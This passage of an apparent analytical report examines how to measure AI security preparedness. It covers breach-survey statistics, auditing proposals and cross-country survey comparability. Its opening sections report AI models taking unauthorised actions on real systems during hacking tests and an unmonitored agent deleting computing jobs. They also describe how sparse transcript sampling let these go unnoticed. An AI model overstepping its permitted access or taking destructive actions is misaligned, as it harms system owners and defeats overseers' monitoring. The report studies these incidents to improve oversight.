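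The cases in which models reached real systems happened during hacking tests. Anthropic reported three such cases on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. The tests in the July report ran on another organisation's systems, where a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on that configuration as the only layer of defence. In a separate case at Britain's AISI, the institute had deliberately provided internet access. The 19 unauthorised actions it recorded, 17 of them by Mythos 5, came from only ten runs, rud.is reports. Both the July tests and AISI's ran with the models' cyber safeguards off, so they don't show how often the public versions would behave this way.

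Anthropic argues that its internal security played no part in the July cases, since the models didn't have to break out of anything. This is fair with respect to RAND's levels, because a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lend a model to a tester with an insecure environment. But the developer chooses its testers and can monitor what the model does for them. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of these transcripts afterwards. According to rud.is, the incidents all occurred in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. If it sampled whole transcripts at random, it had a 98% chance of missing all ten of the AISI runs.

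Detection was slow at Anthropic too. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest of the company's own cases dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, also in April, an outside tip revealed that contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off that access within 90 minutes of learning this, and nobody took any weights. In another case, the company discovered that an unmonitored AI agent was running on a sensitive cluster only after the agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs.

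Anthropic contained the contractors' access quickly, but its own monitoring didn't reveal the problem in any of the three cases. The published cases may make security look worse than it is, since attempts that monitoring stops immediately are less likely to become public.

Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare developers. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed cases of their models entering real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic found its July cases by rereading its transcripts. A developer that never reread its transcripts would have fewer known incidents but might be less prepared.

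Since then Anthropic has moved its own riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation. It has also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate tests from the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it while it works. These practices address the failures Anthropic found, but a tester who needs internet access, as AISI did, can rely only on the stated limits and the monitoring. In those cases Anthropic says it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

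### Secrecy and confidential audits

Developers argue that publishing details of their security would help attackers. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly for this reason and partly to protect its intellectual property. The August risk report lists ten controls on weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on outgoing data, but the company redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six. It also withheld details of specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models.

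This argument is strong for an unfixed weakness, because a thief could go straight to it. It is weaker for a company's overall level of security. Anthropic already says publicly that its protections are not designed to stop states, and a competent state would probably have assumed so. Redactions also protect commercial secrets, so readers can't tell which passages would be dangerous to publish and which would only embarrass the company or harm its business. All full-time employees can read the complete roadmap, so redaction doesn't hide it from insiders.

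Brundage and colleagues propose confidential audits, in which independent auditors would examine a company's internal systems, governance records and information security, interview staff, and check the company's claims. They would read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Financial auditors and penetration testers already work with confidential information in similar ways.

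The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The first matches current best practice. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second soon, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

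An assurance level and a RAND level would work well together. If an auditor reported that a developer had met SL3 and gave the assurance level and date, Aldermoor would learn which attackers the developer could probably stop and how far to trust the finding. The date matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Parts of this already happen at Anthropic. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed every redacted passage to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Since April, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and it must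 approve the reviewers. However, these reviews can be used to compare companies only if the same reviewers apply the same tests to Anthropic's rivals.

Developers usually grant private access through individual contracts and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues suggest rules against shopping for a friendly auditor, a body to oversee auditors, and other ways of paying them. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing.

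Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among priorities for AI security. The paper discloses a similar conflict of interest. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to developers, and one of Irregular's founders also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. Anthropic has promised its own proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund independent evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

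## Do better-prepared organisations suffer less harm?

An auditor can confirm that a company limits who can copy its model weights, but this doesn't show whether companies with such limits suffer less harm. The same is true of Aldermoor's maturity levels and questionnaire answers. In ordinary cybersecurity, fairly good evidence links some preparations to smaller losses. The evidence on attacks against AI systems is much thinner, and the most frequently quoted figures come from studies that included only organisations that had been breached.

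### IBM's breach studies

Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews staff at organisations that have recently suffered a data breach. IBM funds, analyses and publishes the research. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations. About one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of these lacked proper access controls for their AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), such controls mean role-based access and multi-factor authentication on the models themselves. It also notes that IBM sells identity products. The earlier figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

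| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| When the breaches happened | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Breached organisations | 600 | 602 |
| Reported an attack on their AI | 13% (about 78) | 21% (about 126) |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% (all but about 2) | 92% (all but about 10) |
| Average cost of any breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

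The rise from 13% to 21% in the share of organisations reporting a breach that involved their AI is weak evidence of a trend. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and in 2025 another 8% could not say whether their breach involved their AI. If all of those breaches had, the 2025 figure would have been 21%. The fall from 97% to 92% in the share lacking proper controls amounts to about eight more organisations with them.

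IBM also estimated the average cost of breaches in 2026 by the type of attack on AI.

| Type of attack or weakness | Average cost of the breach |
|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious models | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion | $4.72 million |
| Compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins connected to the AI | $4.37 million |

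According to IBM (2026), the most common causes were cloud misconfigurations and compromised connections, at 27% each, so no row describes more than about 34 organisations. The order of the rows may also reflect which incidents victims notice. An attacker can carry out model inversion just by sending queries, so a firm may never discover a case that does little damage, and the cases it does report will look expensive.

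Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, gives an average cost of $5.33 million for breaches with an AI incident and $4.70 million for those without. IBM's overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of breaches had an AI incident. That is more than twice the share with an attack on AI models or applications, so AI incidents probably include breaches involving AI tools that staff used without approval, which 43% of organisations reported.

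### The firms IBM did not interview

IBM (2025) announced the earlier study with the claim that "Ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". Testing this would require data on firms that had no incident. Suppose that 2,000 firms use AI, 100 of them suffer an attack on it in a year, and 92 of those 100 lacked access controls. To tell whether firms without controls were attacked more often, we would also need to know how many of the other 1,900 lacked them.

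| | Attack on AI | No attack | All firms | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: few firms have controls** | | | | |
| Without controls | 92 | 1,748 | 1,840 | 5% |
| With controls | 8 | 152 | 160 | 5% |
| **Case 2: half of firms have controls** | | | | |
| Without controls | 92 | 908 | 1,000 | 9.2% |
| With controls | 8 | 992 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

In case 1, the controls make no difference. In case 2, firms without the controls are 11.5 times as likely to suffer an attack. IBM's 92% figure covers only the first column, which is the same in both cases.

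More generally, if *p* is the share of all firms that have the controls, firms without them are (92 ÷ 8) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as likely to suffer an attack. This ratio is 1 if *p* is 8%. If *p* is 4%, it is about 0.5, which would mean that firms with controls are about twice as likely to be attacked. Nobody has measured *p*. The British government's survey found AI security practices at 24% of firms that use or are considering AI, and the World Economic Forum found checks on AI tools at 64% of organisations. Using those shares as *p* would give ratios of about 3.6 and 20, but neither survey covered access controls, so these results only illustrate how much the ratio depends on *p*.

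IBM's conclusion about types of model has the same problem. It found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors, and inferred that how a firm secures its AI matters more than where the AI comes from. But similar shares of incidents among breached firms would imply similar risks only if about as many firms used each type of model.

A comparison within the 2026 sample looks more promising as evidence that access controls help, but it is uncertain. Of all the breached organisations, 40% used access controls on their AI models and data. If about ten of the organisations with controls had an attack on their AI, then roughly 49% of the organisations without such an attack had controls, against 8% of those with one. However, the 40% counts any access controls, while the 8% counts only proper ones. An organisation whose AI has just been attacked also has good reason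 to decide that its controls were not proper.

IBM can compare breach costs more directly because it interviewed organisations with and without each safeguard. In 2026, breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, and $5.93 million at those that used none. ComplexDiscovery points out that organisations with mature security programmes may both adopt these tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons.

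The average cost per breach can also mislead, because it can rise when a control works. Suppose that, without a new control, a group of firms would suffer ten breaches, eight costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each. If the control stops seven of the $1 million breaches, the firms' total loss falls from $28 million to $21 million, but the average cost per breach rises from $2.8 million to $7 million.

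### Large firms have more plans and more breaches

Including firms without breaches doesn't solve every problem in comparing preparedness with harm. The British survey drew businesses at random, and DSIT found that businesses in the best-prepared size group reported the most trouble.

| Size of business | Has a formal incident response plan | Reported a breach or attack in the past year |
|---|---|---|
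| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 21% | 42% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 57% | 65% |
| Large (250 or more) | 76% | 69% |

A large firm has more staff to receive fraudulent emails and more systems to attack. It may also notice more attacks, and DSIT cautions that small firms may have less sophisticated monitoring. The survey includes failed attempts, so a firm that spots and deletes a phishing email is counted as having been attacked.

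Firm size can even hide a real benefit of having a plan. Suppose 1,000 micro and 1,000 large businesses have plans and report breaches at DSIT's rates for their size, and that at either size, firms with a plan are ten percentage points less likely to report a breach. Among micro businesses, 34% of those with a plan and 44% of those without would report one. Among large businesses, the figures would be 67% and 77%. Yet in the combined group, 60% of firms with a plan would report a breach, against 52% of firms without, because most of the firms with plans are large.

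The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) compares two interviews with each of 1,247 medium and large businesses and high-income charities. Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview were more likely to have improved their basic controls by the second. At the second interview, 57% of them reported a new harmful incident, compared with 16% of organisations that had reported no incident at the first. A survey taken only at the second date would therefore find many organisations with both new controls and recent harm, which could make the controls look useless.

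### Insurance claims and certificates

Insurers have data on customers who claim and customers who don't, so they can compare claim rates between firms with and without a given security control. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies linking security controls to outcomes at real organisations. Many of the studies used insurance claims. The best predictors of bad outcomes were how many systems a firm exposed to attack and how slowly it installed security fixes. In a 2023 study by the broker Marsh, firms that said they did not harden their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as firms that said they did. The ratio for multi-factor authentication was 1.44, the lowest of the 11 controls Marsh tested.

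That last result is odd, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may introduce it unevenly, or that Marsh's customers may face more capable attackers. They conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. If so, questionnaires that cover only whether a firm has a control miss the more important factor.

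None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Marsh compared firms one control at a time, so some of its ratios may reflect other differences between careful and careless firms. Eleven of the studies came from industry, and both reviewers were affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they used. The reviewers are somewhat reassured that the most effective measures are routine maintenance, which earns sellers little money.

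The most quoted result is for Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* reports that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure is unrelated to IBM's 92% and is better evidence because it compares claims with and without the controls. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%, based on 2022 claims by organisations with the same insurance policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

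The difference in insurance claims can't quite prove that certification reduces harm, because organisations mostly choose whether to apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified in early 2024. In DSIT's evaluation, certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those that had never been certified, and thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls anyway. If they were right, much of the difference in claims comes from who applies. But 35% of certified organisations first became certified mainly because government contracts required it. An insurer could check whether the difference is as large for this group, whose reason for applying had little to do with being careful.

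St James's Place, a British pensions company, required its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain the stricter, independently tested version of the certificate. Its head of cyber security reports about 80% fewer incidents since. Because certification was required, the fall is harder to explain by more careful firms choosing to certify. But there was no comparison group, and a quieter year or other new measures could account for part of the fall.

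The evaluation also cites research in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. As Woods and Seymour explain, that research used four hypothetical companies and assumed that they installed fixes promptly. It also tested randomly chosen software flaws, whereas real attackers choose flaws that work.

The evidence from insurers and Cyber Essentials all concerns ordinary cybersecurity. It applies to attacks made with AI to the extent that these exploit unpatched software or exposed systems. Cyber Essentials was designed with attackers in mind who come in over the internet using publicly known tools, and the hidden line in the garage's invoice to Aldermoor is not that kind of attack.

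### What tests add

Having a control can have quite different effects from being able to use it. In a study of ransomware that Woods and Seymour reviewed, organisations with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as those without. But 65% of organisations that were able to recover paid, compared with 84% of the rest. A recovery drill measures that ability better than asking whether an organisation has backups. IBM's 2025 report found that organisations that hired people to attack their systems had breaches costing about $184,000 less than average, though again better-run firms may simply do more testing.

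Laboratory contests avoid that problem because researchers decide which defences are present. *Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021) studied ordinary security controls using a capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants try to break into prepared systems.

The best experimental evidence for AI systems so far comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt agent incidents. Because they held everything else constant, the request for the user's confirmation must have prevented the harm in those cases. This is stronger causal evidence than IBM's interviews, but it covers only the situations they rebuilt. Companies' published red-team results usually show how often an attack succeeds, but seldom whether firms that do well in tests have fewer real incidents.

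### Why a score ages

A preparedness score measures a firm's defences, but the harm those defences prevent also depends on the attackers. Suppose Aldermoor installs security fixes 20 days after their release and Thornleigh installs them after two. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, neither firm is exposed, and a study comparing the two would find that patching speed makes no difference. If attackers need only 12 hours, as Anthropic's model did with the Firefox fixes, Aldermoor is exposed for 19.5 days after each fix and Thornleigh for 1.5. Each firm's score for patching time would be the same in both cases.

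Similarly, an older OpenAI model never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, while a newer one always did against the same defences.

Evidence about which controls matter also goes out of date. Woods and Seymour wrote in early 2024 that none of the controls in their review would stop a faked voice or video of a company's leader, and that there was no evidence yet that such fakes were a major risk. In IBM's 2026 study, a quarter of organisations that suffered a malicious attack said the attackers had used AI, and deepfakes and impersonation made up 45% of those AI-driven attacks, or about one malicious attack in nine. Multi-factor authentication came last in Marsh's 2023 study but is among the top controls in a later one, according to Risk Academy's *Incident response, MFA, and EDR rank as top controls*. The change could reflect changes in the attacks or in the questions asked.

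IBM's latest figures are dated in the same way, because they cover breaches only up to February 2026, two months before Anthropic previewed Mythos. Ponemon contacted the same organisations again in May, and 456 replied. Of the 356 that had heard of models like Mythos, 85% planned to spend more on security. Only later breaches will show whether the extra spending reduces harm.

### A study that would settle it

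Researchers would have to start studying firms before any incidents occur. They could randomly sample firms that use AI agents within each size band, give each one the usual questionnaire and maturity assessment, and inspect its settings. They would then offer a randomly chosen half of the firms a specific control immediately, such as requiring a person to confirm any change an assistant makes to payment details, and offer the other half the same control a year later. Every firm would need the same logging from the start, because firms that monitor more closely find more incidents.

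At the end of the year, the researchers would compare all the firms that received the early offer with all those that did not, including firms that accepted the control but never switched it on. Leaving those firms out would again mix the effect of the control with the difference between careful and careless firms. The researchers could also check whether firms with high scores at the start had suffered less harm than others of the same size, which is what buyers of these assessments want to know.

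Studies of whether preparedness reduces harm should count harmful incidents instead of comparing average losses, because a few severe cases can determine an average. In DSIT's survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, while the top 5% cost £4,000 or more.

The main obstacle is that harmful attacks on AI are still uncommon. If 5% of firms suffer one in a year and the control halves that, the study needs about 900 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% do, it needs about 4,700 in each group. A red team that attacks every firm, without telling staff when, would produce results much faster. If its attacks succeeded against 40% of unprotected firms and 20% of protected ones, about 80 firms in each group would be enough. The study would still need data on real incidents to show whether a control that works against a red team also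 works against criminals.

Even a well-run trial could overstate the benefit to a country, because criminals who fail at one firm may move on to another. Protected firms would then gain while total losses stayed the same. Researchers could test for this by offering the security control to nearly all firms in some sectors and few in others, then checking whether unprotected firms fare worse in sectors where most firms have it.

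Governments could run a trial within programmes they already have. Britain paid for 554 small organisations in vulnerable sectors to obtain the stricter Cyber Essentials certificate. If half of them had been randomly assigned to wait a year, there would have been enough firms for the red-team comparison, but not for a comparison based on real attacks on AI.

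## When can preparedness scores from two countries be compared?

KPMG Japan's *Cyber Security Survey 2026* (2026) found that 22.4% of listed Japanese companies audit or review their own use of AI. DSIT found that 24% of British businesses that use AI or are considering it have security practices for it. The surveys overlapped in late 2025, but their similar figures are not evidence that Japanese and British firms are equally prepared. KPMG wrote to 4,035 listed companies and received 424 replies, whereas DSIT surveyed businesses of every size. KPMG also asked about audits and reviews, while DSIT asked about security practices, which a firm can have without ever auditing them.

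International surveys avoid some of these problems by asking the same questions in several countries. Even then, countries whose firms are equally well protected can get different scores because of chance or differences in the mix of firms that answered, how people understood the questions, the law, or how much AI is in use.

### Too few firms in each country

Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 security decision-makers in ten countries for *Bridging the Cyber Resiliency Gap* (2026), by the risk consultancy Kroll. Kroll publishes the number of respondents in each country.

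If Sapio had drawn these people at random, a percentage *p* from *n* answers would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). About 95 of every 100 such samples would give a percentage within that distance of the true figure. The margin is widest at 50%, where it equals 98 ÷ √*n* percentage points.

| Country | Respondents | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 450 | ±5 points |
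| UK and Ireland together | 150 | ±8 points |
| Japan | 125 | ±9 points |
| Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | 50 each | ±14 points |
| Australia | 25 | ±20 points |

Random sampling is a generous assumption for a commercial survey of executives, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The margin of error for a gap between two countries is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. It is about 15 points for the United States and Singapore, and 24 for Singapore and Australia, so chance alone could explain the difference if 60% of Singaporean respondents and 40% of Australian ones had a plan for AI incidents. Rankings make this worse because they draw attention to the highest and lowest scores. If ten countries each had 50 respondents and a true rate of 50%, the top and bottom countries would still differ by about 22 points on average.

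DSIT surveyed 2,112 businesses, but weighting the answers to match the business population reduces the effective sample to 1,376 and widens the margin of error from 2.1 to 2.6 points. DSIT also does not report any figure with an effective sample below 30, a rule that would exclude Kroll's Australian group even before weighting. A survey needs about 770 respondents in each of two countries to measure the gap between them to within five points.

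Kroll's headline results combine all ten countries. This avoids the small groups, but Americans supply 45% of the answers. If 80% of American firms and 60% of all others had suffered an incident, the combined figure would be 69%, compared with 62% if the nine country groups in the table counted equally.

### Different firms in each sample

Among KPMG's respondents, 43% of companies with at least 10,000 employees audit or review their use of AI, compared with about 18% of smaller ones. A survey that reaches more large companies in one country will therefore make that country look better prepared, even if companies of the same size are equally likely to have this control in both countries.

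| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms with the control | 20% | 20% |
| Large firms with the control | 70% | 70% |
| Firms in the sample | 80% small, 20% large | 40% small, 60% large |
| Published result | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30% | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50% |
| Result for a common mix of 60% small, 40% large | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40% | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40% |

Applying one mix of firms to both countries is called standardisation, and here it removes the whole gap. However, the choice of mix can change which country scores higher. If Country B's rates were 30% for small firms and 60% for large ones, it would score 36% to Country A's 30% with a mix of 80% small firms, but 48% to Country A's 50% with a mix of 40% small firms. Publishing the rate for each size class lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the mix.

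Whether to standardise depends on the question. If Country A's economy really does consist mostly of small firms, 30% is the correct share of firms with the control, and a minister planning support for them needs that number. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016), which scores management practices at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries, instead gives larger firms more weight in its national averages. Those averages describe an economy better than they describe its typical firm.

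Firm size sometimes explains only part of the gap between two countries. In PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025), 27% of all firms had suffered a breach costing at least $1 million in the past three years. The figure was 37% among American firms and 41% among firms with revenue of $5 billion or more. The larger firms made up a third of the sample, which implies a rate of about 20% for the rest. For size alone to explain the American figure, about 80% of the American firms would need revenue of $5 billion or more. That seems unlikely, so other differences between countries probably matter too.

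Standardising by sector as well as size quickly leaves too few firms in each group for a precise estimate. KPMG found that 47% of financial firms regularly assess the security of outside AI services, compared with 18% of all firms. Judging from the published percentages, only 8 of 17 financial firms gave that answer, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 69%.

### The same question with a different meaning

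Even two identical samples can give misleading results if people in different countries interpret the questions differently. Statisticians describe this with a simple model:

answer = country intercept + loading × true preparedness + error

True preparedness is how well the firm could cope, which nobody observes directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when true preparedness rises by one unit. The intercept reflects how high or low firms in that country generally tend to answer, and the error is random.

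Suppose firms rate themselves from 1 to 5. Each unit of true preparedness adds one point to a firm's score in both countries (a loading of 1), but the score starts from an intercept of 1 in Country A and 1.5 in Country B. If average true preparedness is 2 in both, Country A scores 3 and Country B scores 3.5, although their firms are equally prepared. Because the loadings are equal, researchers can still compare how preparedness relates to other factors, such as staff training, in the two countries. They can also compare the gap between large and small firms in each country, because the intercept cancels out when they subtract one group's score from the other's. If Country B's loading were only 0.5, the same real gap would look half as wide there.

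According to Steenkamp and Baumgartner's *Assessing Measurement Invariance in Cross-National Consumer Research* (1998), the kind of equivalence researchers need depends on the comparison they want to make. Comparing relationships requires matching loadings across countries. Comparing average answers also requires matching intercepts, as *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) explains.

To test whether scores are comparable, researchers ask several questions about the same thing and fit the model to all countries at once. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, followed by the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) accepts equal intercepts only if a common measure of fit, which has a maximum of 1, falls by less than 0.01 and other conditions are met. DSIT and the World Economic Forum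 each asked only one question about AI security controls, which is too few for this test.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement-invariance test for questions about AI security. The closest may be *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which measured public support for military AI in nine countries. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the fit by only 0.002, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015 when the study treated support as a single scale. Researchers could therefore compare which factors were associated with support in each country, but had to be cautious about comparing average levels of support. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) had a better result for a media-literacy scale in the United States and Singapore, where requiring equal intercepts lowered the fit by 0.008. Comparable questions are therefore possible, at least for two countries and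 a different subject.

Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, report that researchers have often had to reject equivalence, the assumption that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each country. In one case, people in different countries understood "social security system" differently when asked how proud they were of theirs. Similarly, security chiefs asked about "AI incidents" could think of a chatbot's mistake in one country and a break-in in another.

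*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) treats its country scores on social liberalism as a ranking rather than a measurement. It reports more confidence in gaps between groups within a country, because those groups answered the same questionnaire.

The model assumes that one underlying quality produces all the answers. This fits a set of questions about confidence better than a checklist of controls. Aldermoor's preparedness consists of its list of AI systems, its permission limits and its drills, and it can have any of these without the others. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that equivalence tests are of limited use for such checklists, and that researchers should check whether the total score relates to outside results as expected. For AI security, the outside result could be a red team's success rate. If firms with seven controls out of ten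 resist about the same share of attacks in Japan as in Britain, the checklist probably measures much the same thing in both. Some researchers doubt that failed equivalence tests matter as much as most of the field believes. Welzel and colleagues called the problem "overstated" in the title of a 2023 article, and Meuleman and colleagues published a reply defending the tests.

The language of a questionnaire and respondents' answering habits also affect scores. In a study of 26 countries, Harzing found that national traits such as collectivism influence how readily people agree with statements or choose extreme answers. Respondents also chose more answers from the middle of the scale in English and more extreme ones in their native language. An English questionnaire could therefore make German firms look more moderate than American ones.

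Differences in how readily firms choose the top answer are a particular problem for results that count only that answer. Suppose 40% of firms in each of two countries have strong defences, and only these firms choose "very capable". If three-quarters of them choose it in one country and a quarter in the other, the published figures are 30% and 10%. Adding the firms that chose "somewhat capable" would bring both figures to 40% if all the remaining strong firms, and no weaker firms, had chosen it.

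Some survey organisations adjust the answers instead. ADP Research Institute (2021) developed a method to remove differences between countries that come from styles of answering. But a habit of giving high marks is hard to distinguish from real preparedness, and an adjustment that sets every country's average to the same value would erase differences in both.

Short questionnaires can also make scores unreliable. *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026) surveyed staff across a global organisation that limited the survey's length to protect working time. The internal consistency of its scales ranged from only 0.23 to 0.67, where 1 is ideal. This random noise hides real relationships, though it doesn't push a country's average in one direction. *When technology is not enough* (2025) compared security culture in two countries and found a significant difference on only one dimension.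 With just 34 respondents in one country, the survey could easily have missed other differences.

### Rating the same invented firms

A survey can measure differences in how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, introduced the method. An AI security survey could describe three firms:

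- Ashby's AI assistant can change suppliers' bank details without approval, and nobody knows who can switch it off.
- Birchall lists its AI systems and requires a person to approve payment changes, but never tests them.
- Corrin does what Birchall does, and its red team attacks each system every three months.

Respondents rate how prepared their own firm and these three are for attacks on their AI systems, on a scale of 1 to 5. Here are invented answers from Aldermoor's security chief and a Japanese counterpart.

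| | Ashby | Birchall | Corrin | Own firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor's chief | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Japanese insurer's chief | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Aldermoor's raw score is 4 and the Japanese insurer's is 3. But Aldermoor's chief rates it level with Birchall, while the Japanese insurer's chief rates it between Birchall and Corrin. Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from below Ashby to above Corrin. Aldermoor is in the fourth and the Japanese insurer is in the fifth.

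In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to act. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, and China had nothing comparable, yet the Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese did. Comparing respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of invented people in vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a man in one vignette who cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

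The method works only if people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the invented cases, and if everyone understands those cases the same way. Security chiefs might rate their own firms more generously, and "red team" might mean an outside attack exercise in one country and an automated scan in another. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested changes to the method by randomly giving people different versions, and researchers could do the same with security chiefs. But the invented cases cannot correct for what people don't know, as with Aldermoor before it discovered its email assistant.

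Interviewers can also do the scoring. In international management surveys, interviewers have asked plant managers open questions by telephone and marked the answers against a common grid, without telling the managers beforehand that they would be scored. Scores from a similar interview about AI security would depend less on each manager's idea of what "well prepared" means.

### Reporting laws and recorded incidents

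Incident counts depend on how many attacks occur, how many of them firms notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose firms in one country suffer 200 attacks on their AI systems, notice half and voluntarily report 20% of those. The official count is 20. Firms in another country suffer half as many attacks, but they notice 90% of them and report 80% of those because the law requires it. The count there is 72. An index that treats more incidents as a sign of weakness would rank these countries the wrong way round.

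Reported illness can be higher where people are healthier. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, which has the longest life expectancy in India and the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar has poor medical facilities and reports the least. This is only an analogy for the effect of reporting laws, and duties to report AI incidents are too new to show how much they raise the count.

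Countries also differ in what they count. In Britain's survey, when a break-in leads to ransomware and other malicious software, DSIT records only the main crime. A country that counted each step would record three crimes. Since 2024/2025, DSIT has counted ransomware as a crime only if the attacker demanded a ransom. Before 2016, the British government ran a survey that recruited volunteers online and gave more weight to large businesses, and DSIT says its results cannot be compared with the current ones. Surveys from two countries whose methods differ this much are unlikely to be comparable either.

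Laws may also affect firms' confidence. Suppose two firms in different countries have the same eight controls, but the law requires eight in the first country and sixteen in the second. The first firm may say it is adequately prepared, and the second may say it is not. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Risk Tops Global Executive Concerns as AI-Powered Attacks Outpace Defenses* describes how far the rules already differ between the EU, the United States and Britain.

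EY (2026) asked security leaders at large organisations to rate how well they could see and protect each kind of asset. Most of the sectors that reported the fewest poorly protected assets, including banking, insurance and government, typically face stricter security rules. KPMG also suggests that regulation is one reason sectors differ in how often they assess AI services. Rules may lead firms to adopt more controls, regulated firms may have learned what to answer, or both. A survey that asks about specific controls as well as confidence could help separate these effects.

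### How much AI there is to protect

Firms that use no AI can't suffer an attack on their AI. Suppose 60% of firms in one country use AI agents, and 6% of all firms suffer an attack on those agents. In another country, 20% use agents and 3% of all firms are attacked. The attack rate across all firms is twice as high in the first country, but among firms that use agents it is lower, at 10% against 15%.

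Low AI use can also make firms look careless. KPMG found that 37% of Japanese listed firms do not assess the security of outside AI services, and suggests that limited AI use may explain some of the differences between sectors.

Dependence on foreign suppliers also affects whether scores can be compared. In June 2026, an American directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had been able to identify which users were foreign nationals, a Singaporean bank using those models would have lost its assistant, while an American bank with identical controls would have kept its own. Both banks would get the same score on a questionnaire about controls.

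### How published comparisons fare

Vendors often invite readers to compare countries. Cohesity's *Global Cyber Resilience Report* sorts markets into "risk-ready" and "risk-exposed". ManageEngine's *The big picture* draws on more than 1,500 respondents in Britain, Spain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and gives results by country. Larger studies cover so many countries that each has few respondents. The table shows how large a gap chance could produce between two countries with results near 50%, even with random sampling.

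| Survey | Countries | Respondents per country | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
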